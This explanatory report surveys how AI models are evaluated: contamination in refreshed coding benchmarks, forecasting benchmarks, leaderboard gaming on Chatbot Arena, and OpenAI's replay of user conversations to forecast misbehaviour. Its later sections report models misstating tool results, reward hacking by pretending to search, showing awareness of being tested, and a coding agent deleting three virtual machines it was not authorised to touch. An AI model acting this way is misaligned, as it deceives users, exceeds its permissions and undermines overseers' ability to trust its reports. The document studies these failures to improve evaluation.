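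| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |

The models were the same in both months. February's tasks may have been easier, but Nebius also changed its method. It removed a limit of 80 steps per task, stopped giving the models worked demonstrations and added the function names. Claude Code, a product that runs Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own program, rose by only 5.5 points, from 52.9% to 58.4%. The step limit was part of Nebius's program, so the new method may explain a good part of the larger gains, though the evidence is weak with so few tasks.

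Scores on fixed suites can also change when the testing method changes. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that scores on the same problems rose significantly after the group upgraded its test program in February 2026.

Organisers can limit the drift by making new questions resemble old ones. Liu and colleagues listed typical features of the original images and searched for recent pictures that shared them. Across six models, the correlation between scores on the old and new sets was 0.89 for average scores but only 0.52 for scores on individual kinds of task. After a refill, overall rankings therefore seem more reliable than claims about particular skills, though six models are too few to be sure. The more common precaution is to compare models only within a round. LiveBench allows this because each release has one set of tasks and one way of judging them, according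 to Epoch AI's *LiveBench*.

Testing old and new models on the same questions costs money, and companies withdraw old models. SWE-rebench's leaderboard for February 2026 has 97 entries but scores for only 34 of them. A reader who wants to compare a current model with one from 2024 has to do so through a series of comparisons with models in between, each of which adds some error.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

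If leaked problems raise a model's score, the score should fall on problems published after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench reported such a drop in 2024. A programming model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did much worse on problems from the contest site LeetCode if they had appeared since September 2023, around the end of its training. The scores of OpenAI's GPT models stayed fairly stable over the same months, though they should have fallen too if the newer problems were simply harder.

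SWE-rebench's first results, from early 2025, are harder to interpret. Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on both SWE-bench Verified and new tasks from March and April, and all seven did worse on the new tasks. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on the new tasks, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 11.3% and 9.3%. But the new tasks came from many more projects and had passed only automated checks, so they may have been harder or less fair.

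The March version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified, but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. Leaks from the old test or tuning to it could produce this pattern. The evidence is weak, however, because the March version was 2.6 points ahead on tasks from January and each round had only about a hundred tasks.

Results for a single model can also mislead. GPT-4.1 was the only model whose score dropped noticeably between the January round and the March–April round, from 31.1% to 26.7%. OpenAI says the model's training data ended in June 2024, before either round, so it probably hadn't seen any of the tasks.

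To measure the effect of a leak directly, researchers have to control which answers leak. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. Singh then trained two versions of each of two models, giving one version the answers to half of the tasks and the other version the answers to the remaining half. Accuracy was about 25% without the leak, as expected from guessing, and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher with it.

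When Singh reworded the tasks or changed their structure, an advantage of 2.8 to 10.3 points remained. Rewriting old questions is therefore a poor substitute for collecting new ones. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, though, because Singh repeated each leaked record 32 times in training and used tasks that couldn't be solved by skill.

### Why a recent date doesn't guarantee a clean item

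*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well a model predicts newly published text, rather than how well it answers questions. The texts include news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. The better the model predicts each next word, the fewer bits a computer needs to store the text with the model's help. In a test of 80 models on 7,000 texts collected in July 2026, Google's Gemma 4 31B did best, compressing them to an average of 6% of their original size.

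Despite the benchmark's name, Tan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that a model hasn't trained on the texts. Publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete, and a new page may copy an old one. The risk grows as the collection ages.

Without new problems, a refilled benchmark becomes a fixed test set. Once every model's training data extend past the date of the last problem, evaluators can no longer use the date labels to select problems newer than a model's training data. The newest problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench date from April 2025. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench v6* still uses that version to rank 45 models, and the leader, Kimi K2.6, came out long after the last problem was published.

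Organisers can only use a software repair as a test question after the project's maintainers have merged it, so the answer is already on the web when the test begins. An agent with internet access can look it up, even if its training data ended years earlier. SWE-rebench turns off web search in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to prevent this. Another product had no such setting, so Nebius checked by hand that it hadn't found the answers online. Epoch AI cuts off network access in its own tests and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the repair.

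### Questions about the future

ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, uses only questions about future events, whose answers nobody knows when the models respond. The answers therefore can't leak, so the benchmark can safely let models search the web.

Every two weeks, the organisers release a new set of questions. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Software generates others from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. For each question, a forecaster gives the probability p that the event will happen. The organisers then calculate the Brier score

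(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In July 2024, about 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model of the time. By October 2025, the institute put the superforecasters' score at 0.081 and that of the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. GPT-4.5 had overtaken the public. Being off by 28 percentage points on every question would give a score of 0.081, and being off by 32 points would give 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up with the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

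GPT-4.5 came out in 2025, so it never answered the superforecasters' questions before their outcomes were known. The institute therefore had to adjust for question difficulty, much as in the example of models A and B. It treats each Brier score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and estimates both from all the answers. Models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare the human results from 2024 with those of later models. If the later questions were harder in ways that affect people and models differently, the adjustment will be wrong.

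The main drawback of forecasting benchmarks is the wait for results. A question about prices in 30 days takes 30 days to score, and some of ForecastBench's questions are about events years away. A company that wants to release a model next week can't wait that long, and it may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

The outcomes of many questions also depend on the same events. If 40 questions ask whether different share prices will rise this month, a market crash settles most of them at once. With 500 questions in 50 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the formula for clustered draws gives an effective sample size of 500/3.7, or about 135. Running rounds over many months helps more than adding questions to one round, since later rounds cover different events.

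Even on new forecasting questions, a model that sees the current prediction market price can score well without skill by repeating it. Questions based on data series better measure the model's own forecasting, because there is usually no market price to copy.

### Small rounds and narrow sources

New problems arrive slowly, which keeps monthly rounds small. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on SWE-rebench's 57 tasks from February 2026, with a reported standard error of 0.66 points. That error reflects only how much the score varied across repeated attempts at the same tasks. The model solved 34 tasks in all five attempts and 17 in none, so its score depended far more on which tasks were in the round than on chance variation between attempts. Treating the tasks as a random sample gives a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% margin of error of about 12 points.

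Comparisons between models are more precise than this, because all the models face the same tasks. But Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 0.9 points, or half a task, and the top 12 systems were within 6 points of each other, or about three tasks.

Nebius responded by collecting tasks over a longer period. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a batch of 110 tasks covering March, April and part of May 2026. If those tasks vary as much as February's, the margin of error shrinks from about 12 points to between 8 and 9. But the oldest tasks are a couple of months old when the results appear, so a newly released model is more likely to have been trained on them.

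More questions don't always settle which model is better. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined comparisons between leading models on ten benchmarks. In more than half of them, the model with the higher average had a lead that was tiny compared with the variation between tasks, didn't win clearly more often than it lost, or would have fallen behind if a few tasks had been removed. On MMLU, these problems were about as common with all 57 subjects as with seven, probably because the models have different strengths.

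The rounds aren't random samples of programmers' work. Contest problems are short, self-contained puzzles with exact answers. SWE-rebench draws on more projects than the 12 behind SWE-bench Verified, but its filters admit only public Python projects with suitable licences, and only repairs that came with tests. Fewer than 5% of the pull requests that Nebius collected became tasks. A company with an old private system in another language, or a programmer designing something new, would learn little from the score. Nobody can turn the score into a failure rate for everyday work.

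The selection of tasks matters less for ranking models or detecting leaks, because every model faces the same selection. It matters much more for predicting how useful a model will be at work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review changes that had passed the automated tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted many of these changes into their projects' official code. The original repairs in METR's sample were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines. SWE-rebench also uses a project's tests to determine success, so newer tasks alone won't show whether a maintainer would accept the code.

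## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by live user votes

Coding and forecasting benchmarks need questions with checkable answers, which excludes much of what people ask a chatbot. Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in April 2023, lets users judge the answers instead. It became the best-known public ranking of language models, and companies began to advertise their places on it. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena.

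### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the models, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a company's reputation shouldn't sway the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024.

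A plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each contestant a single strength, ξ. The probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A's strength is 0.5 higher than model B's, A should win about 62% of their battles, because 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62. The published ratings use a scale from chess, on which this gap is about 87 points.

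Ratings near the top are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model would beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 rating points, or an average of about three points per place.

Chiang and colleagues expected live questions to avoid the contamination that spoils fixed tests. Arena has no question list to leak or answer key to memorise. The questions were also varied. Software sorted them into 600 topics, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. Developers can still see questions, however, which may give them ways to climb the ranking other than answering well whatever people ask. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to it, and it can see how its models score.

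### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place Arena rating of 1417. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that they show long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Neowin reports that the unmodified Maverick later ranked below rivals that were months old.

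A developer doesn't need leaked questions to gain places this way. It only needs to know what kind of answer the voters like.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 2 million battles. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They found that companies could test unreleased versions under code names and publish only the score of the best one. They counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025. These counts are approximate because they identified the owners mainly by asking the models who had made them.

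The audit also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data through its models' battles and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the audit's 8.8%. Most of the difference arises because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models raises it to 38.6%.

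A developer that tests more versions also collects more prompts. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. A developer with December's data therefore had an advantage in January, although most questions were new.

Singh and colleagues measured the value of this data by training three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested each version against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

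| Arena share of training material | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted "112% gain" is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a fixed test judged by GPT-4o. LMArena replied that a result on such a test is no evidence of a gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair about the size of the gain, because if human voters had agreed with GPT-4o, the model would have gained about 200 rating points, more than three times the gap between first and twentieth place. But Arena-Hard's rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, so some benefit on Arena is likely.

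The experiment is weaker evidence of overfitting. MMLU scores stayed roughly flat, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so it can't show whether a model has become better at conversation in general. Open-ended questions from another source would have been a better check.

### The best of 27 versions

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest rating. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about two standard errors better than it is (the standard error is the typical size of the random error in a rating). The company has selected partly for luck, as it would on a fixed test, even though every voter asked a new question.

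For evenly matched models, the standard error after n votes is about 2/√n on the scale of strengths, or 347/√n rating points. At three points per place, the best of 27 gains:

| Votes per version | Standard error (points) | Expected inflation (points) | Places gained near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 22 | about 7 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 13 | about 4 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7 | about 2 |

LMArena itself calculated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes produces a gain of about 11 points, close to the simple formula's 14.

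When similar versions of a model are tested on the same fixed benchmark, they share much of the random error in their scores. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that picking the best of 27 related versions may therefore require the same correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, each version collects its own votes, so its random error is largely independent of the others'.

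Cohere tested this by submitting the same model twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. But a company that can withdraw the lower-scoring copy can still get a higher score by chance.

Real versions also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of such versions and found that testing 20 raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper still gives a higher figure of about 100 points from ten versions. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen how much the versions differed in quality, and added that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

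Part of the simulated gain is real, meaning that voters would prefer the chosen version again. New votes would remove the part that came from luck, but not the real part. Whether the real part is progress depends on what voters reward.

### Who votes and what they reward

Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. They warned that questions typed into a chat website may not resemble those in business software or specialised fields. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. A model that the operators retired early therefore keeps a rating based on an earlier mix of questions.

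Voters often miss factual errors. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of battles, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. They preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama 2 13B in 87% to 89% of battles, while the voters preferred it in 81%. Careless voting narrowed the gap between the models but didn't reverse their order.

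A shared taste for a certain style can do more damage, because it raises some models above others and more votes don't average it out. The usual correction adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B + βx)))

Here x is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and β is how strongly voters favour longer answers. Headings, lists and bold text get similar terms. The software estimates β along with the strengths, so the ratings compare the models as if their answers had the same length and format. Arena applies a style correction to ordinary chat. In August 2025, it left the correction off its search leaderboard because style affected those votes differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

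This correction adjusts only for features that the operators measure. Counting words or headings doesn't detect flattery or false confidence. The correction can also go too far, since some long answers win because they are more complete.

Voters don't always favour longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), a separate test of role-playing, the longer answer won only 51% of comparisons. The judges had detailed criteria and had to justify each choice in writing. The answers were also short, so the result doesn't show that requiring written reasons would by itself remove the length bias on Arena.

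The Bradley-Terry formula is especially inaccurate for closely related models, such as the versions a developer compares when choosing which to release. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. The effect was larger when the answers were more similar in wording and formatting, which fits the idea that people judge near-identical answers on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the overall order of the leaderboard.

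Even a perfectly fitted rating would measure what voters like when they vote, which may not be what serves them best. User approval misled OpenAI in the same way in its 2025 trial of GPT-4o.

### What the operators changed

Arena has changed its rules and calculations several times since the audit:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Limited the weight of very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and gave less weight to battles between frequently shown models |
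| September 2025 | Began removing votes from people with abnormal voting patterns, and marking the ratings of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release |
| By April 2026 | Required companies that list a model before its official release to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model |
| May 2026 | Corrected votes from a new type of battle for the answers' position on the screen and for a shared maker with the earlier conversation |

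In June 2026, Arena also launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses behaviour such as file downloads and repeated attempts rather than votes alone.

The written confirmation addresses the Llama 4 problem, and the "preliminary" label addresses lucky scores. Hays and colleagues argue that private testing gives no advantage through luck if the public rating uses only votes collected afterwards. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires new votes before Arena removes the label but doesn't require it to discard the old ones. If the operators keep 3,000 old votes and add 3,000 new ones, the expected score inflation for the best of 27 models falls from 13 points to about 6.

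A company can also gain from luck by publicly entering copies of the same model. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 2026, Hays and colleagues found that entering one extra copy raised some models by seven or more places. They propose that each company rank its own models before seeing the votes, with no model allowed to score higher than one its maker ranked above it.

These simulations don't measure how much private testing goes on now. The policy still lets companies test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and receive conversation data. As Yang and Chen point out, the number of hidden versions isn't public. The new rules should have reduced the advantage from luck, but there is no comparable evidence that companies now adapt their models to Arena less.

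New votes can't remove that adaptation, because they come from similar users with similar tastes. A developer can overfit to live questions by testing many versions on them or by training on the data it collects, even if no question repeats. Detecting this would require a second group of users, drawn from the people the ranking is meant to represent, whose prompts and votes no developer has received. A model that ranks much higher on Arena than with that group has probably been fitted to Arena's voters.

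## OpenAI's replay of recent user conversations before release

Before releasing a model, OpenAI has it write new replies to recent ChatGPT messages, a method the company calls Deployment Simulation. OpenAI uses it to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, in cases per 100,000 replies. Users never see the test replies, so a bad candidate can't harm them as it could in an A/B test.

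### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues describe the procedure, which has six steps:

1. Software draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. A conversation with 20 user messages has 20 chances of selection.
2. It keeps the conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
3. The candidate model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
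4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
5. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the grader for each kind, here a set of written instructions for a language model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
6. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the results with the forecasts.

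Suppose a passenger's third message to the rail company's chatbot asks whether a strike refund covers the return ticket. In a replay, the new version receives all three messages and the old version's replies to the first two, and writes its own answer to the third. The replay stops there because nobody knows how the passenger would have responded to the new answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts.

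### Which conversations the forecasts cover

The study used conversations with four models, all of them "Thinking" versions that reason in writing before they answer:

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
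| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

OpenAI sampled only from users who let it use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded business customers, its own employees, and developers who connect their own software to the models, as well as Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and the coding agent Codex. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying information before the evaluations, and the team published only aggregate figures.

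These privacy rules may bias the sample, because people with something sensitive to discuss have the most reason to opt out or use a Temporary Chat. If harmful replies are more common in those conversations, the forecasts are too low for ChatGPT as a whole. The check after release wouldn't reveal this, because it leaves out the same conversations.

The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate, help with violence or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern misleading conduct, such as inventing the results of a search. The same GPT-5 graders labelled every reply in both the replays and the real conversations, so a forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even if the graders miss many failures in both.

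For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March, before the model's release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any team member looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore blind but not made entirely before release. The team made its forecasts for the earlier models afterwards, when it could already have known how those models behaved.

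### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The replay was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. When the rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses real messages that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of 13 right.

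Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on the extremist-content prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replay got 9 of 10 right and the difficult prompts got 7, which is weak evidence that the replay is better. Only four of the 13 changes were part of the blind forecast for GPT-5.4, and the replay got all four right.

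Across 60 combinations of model and behaviour, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay, compared with 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

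Replaying conversations also showed no overall advantage over assuming no change in the team's main statistical test. The test scores each forecast by how improbable the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were right. The replay's average score was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66.

The results also varied with the version of the analysis:

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against difficult prompts |
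|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered on 20 April, with a more realistic replay | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting two errors in the comparison figures | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both errors had favoured the replay. One was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The team found the errors after seeing the outcomes and says the replay's final advantage over difficult prompts should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts from difficult prompts were also crude, since the team derived each by fitting a line to just three earlier models.

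Individual forecasts ranged from almost exact to badly wrong (all figures are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
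| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the new rate of misleading claims about tools to within 5%, even though that rate had more than tripled (first row). But common behaviours count for more in the overall score, and the large prediction errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed this success.

For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay predicted the rate more accurately than assuming no change did. This comparison favours the replay, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong for behaviours selected for having changed, and nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change. The replay was more accurate for only three of the nine more stable behaviours.

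OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn of a tripling in the rate, but not to confirm that a new model is 20% safer than the old one.

### Calculator hacking and the source of the errors

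The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.1 was the first model known to do this. OpenAI classifies this behavior as reward hacking, which means earning a good grade in training without doing what the grade is meant to reward.

When Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, their automated audit found calculator hacking, so it would have caught the behaviour before release. This was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the months they studied. They call the result limited evidence because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2.

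To find out why, the team ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on GPT-5.4's own conversations. This gave three rates to compare:

- A is the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations.
- B is the rate from GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations.
- C is the rate in real use.

The total error is then a product of two parts:

C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

B/A measures the effect of changed conversations, because the model and the replay software are the same in both runs. C/B measures the effect of an imperfect replay environment, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same. For calculator hacking, C/A is 35.2/1.7, or about 21. Across all 20 behaviours, the largest error with a perfect environment would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking.

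The team suspects the main cause was software that ran the model differently from ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed that software. Misuse of a browser tool may be especially sensitive to such differences.

The small effect of changed conversations is encouraging. GPT-5.4 had written the earlier replies in its own conversations, and users had reacted to them, so B/A includes any gradual effect of the new model on a conversation. But all four models were similar chat products. A model with a major new ability could attract requests that no earlier user would have made, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work in that case.

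The way people use a model also changes while it is in service. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to its hidden instructions may explain some of this. The team had sampled conversations from long periods to cover seasonal differences, but now thinks the most recent ones may work better.

Searching for unknown failures takes more data than bounding the rate of a known one. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. If a grader could recognise every case, finding none would put the upper bound at about 0.4 per 100,000. The team's limit is 2.9 per 100,000, because it assumed that the audit could detect a new pattern only after ten cases and allowed for up to ten unknown patterns. It also assumed that the audit never misses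 a pattern with ten cases, which its single success with calculator hacking can't establish. OpenAI puts the lower limit for estimating known behaviours at about one case in 200,000 messages, which is far too high to reveal a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

### How often models take a replay for a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from real use or a test. Two monitors read the model's written reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and the other looked for metagaming, any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

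| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional evaluations included programming benchmarks, mathematics problems and scenarios that give a model a reason to cheat or deceive. They were easy to spot, often from their format alone, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations that the detector mistook for tests were mostly about homework or came from people trying out the model's abilities.

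The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* concludes that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested". That conclusion is too strong, although the evidence is good for ordinary chat. In the experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, but a candidate model tested before release sees earlier replies written by its predecessor and might detect that their style differs from its own.

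A model's written reasoning may also not show all of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Applying a similar measurement to replays would be a stricter check than asking a model or reading its reasoning. Anthropic's safety reports also cover automated monitoring of how its staff use a model, and one includes a test of evaluation awareness involving transcripts from internal use. This monitoring shows how the current model behaves, while OpenAI's replay is meant to predict how the next one will.

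### Replaying agents that use tools

Agents, which are models that act through tools, are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send requests over the network. By the time of the replay, the files have changed. Giving the candidate live access instead could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as deleting data or leaking a password.

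OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, all of which had a complete record of the code. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original run, so that it can return the same result for the same command and reproduce failures such as a service that was down
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it can execute commands
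- a database of past tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

OpenAI measured realism by showing a judge based on GPT-5.4 the same task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so differences between the models could also have helped the judge identify the simulation.

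This result shows only that one judge couldn't tell the difference. The team had refined the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and both used GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. In similar comparisons for two later models, a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulation for the real one about 42% of the time. It was right about 58% of the time, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

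A second check compared how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved when replaying its own coding tasks with how often it did so in real use. The rates were close, roughly within the margins of error. This supports the forecasts better than the judge's verdict does, because a simulation can look convincing and still change how often a model misbehaves. But the check covered only OpenAI's staff, whose work and permissions may differ greatly from those of hospital or bank staff.

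### The forecasts for later models

OpenAI now publishes forecasts like these in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. An early version appeared for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce prohibited sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. It accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm for each behaviour and made no correction for testing many at once, so some of the changes it called significant may be due to chance.

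For these forecasts, both models replayed the same conversations. Comparing the two replays cancels any error that affects both models equally, but not one that affects only the new model, such as a fault that hides a bad behaviour its predecessor never showed. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in the replay of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the miss with GPT-5.4, that would be weak evidence on its own, but OpenAI had since improved the software. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

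The system card also says that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much. These checks are essential to the method, and OpenAI says it will prioritize them in future. To make them possible, it could store the old software and graders and run them again after release, even if better versions exist by then.

Monitoring of OpenAI's staff partly confirmed the forecast for coding agents. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that a user hadn't approved, and the monitoring found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it wiped three others without asking.

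OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4, where 3 means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Astra had 34 results rated 3 or higher and Sol had 73, a difference too large to be chance. Neither model had a result rated 4, the level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the zero-failure bound, such actions could still occur in up to about 1 in 18,000 similar tasks, and more often if the monitor misses some.

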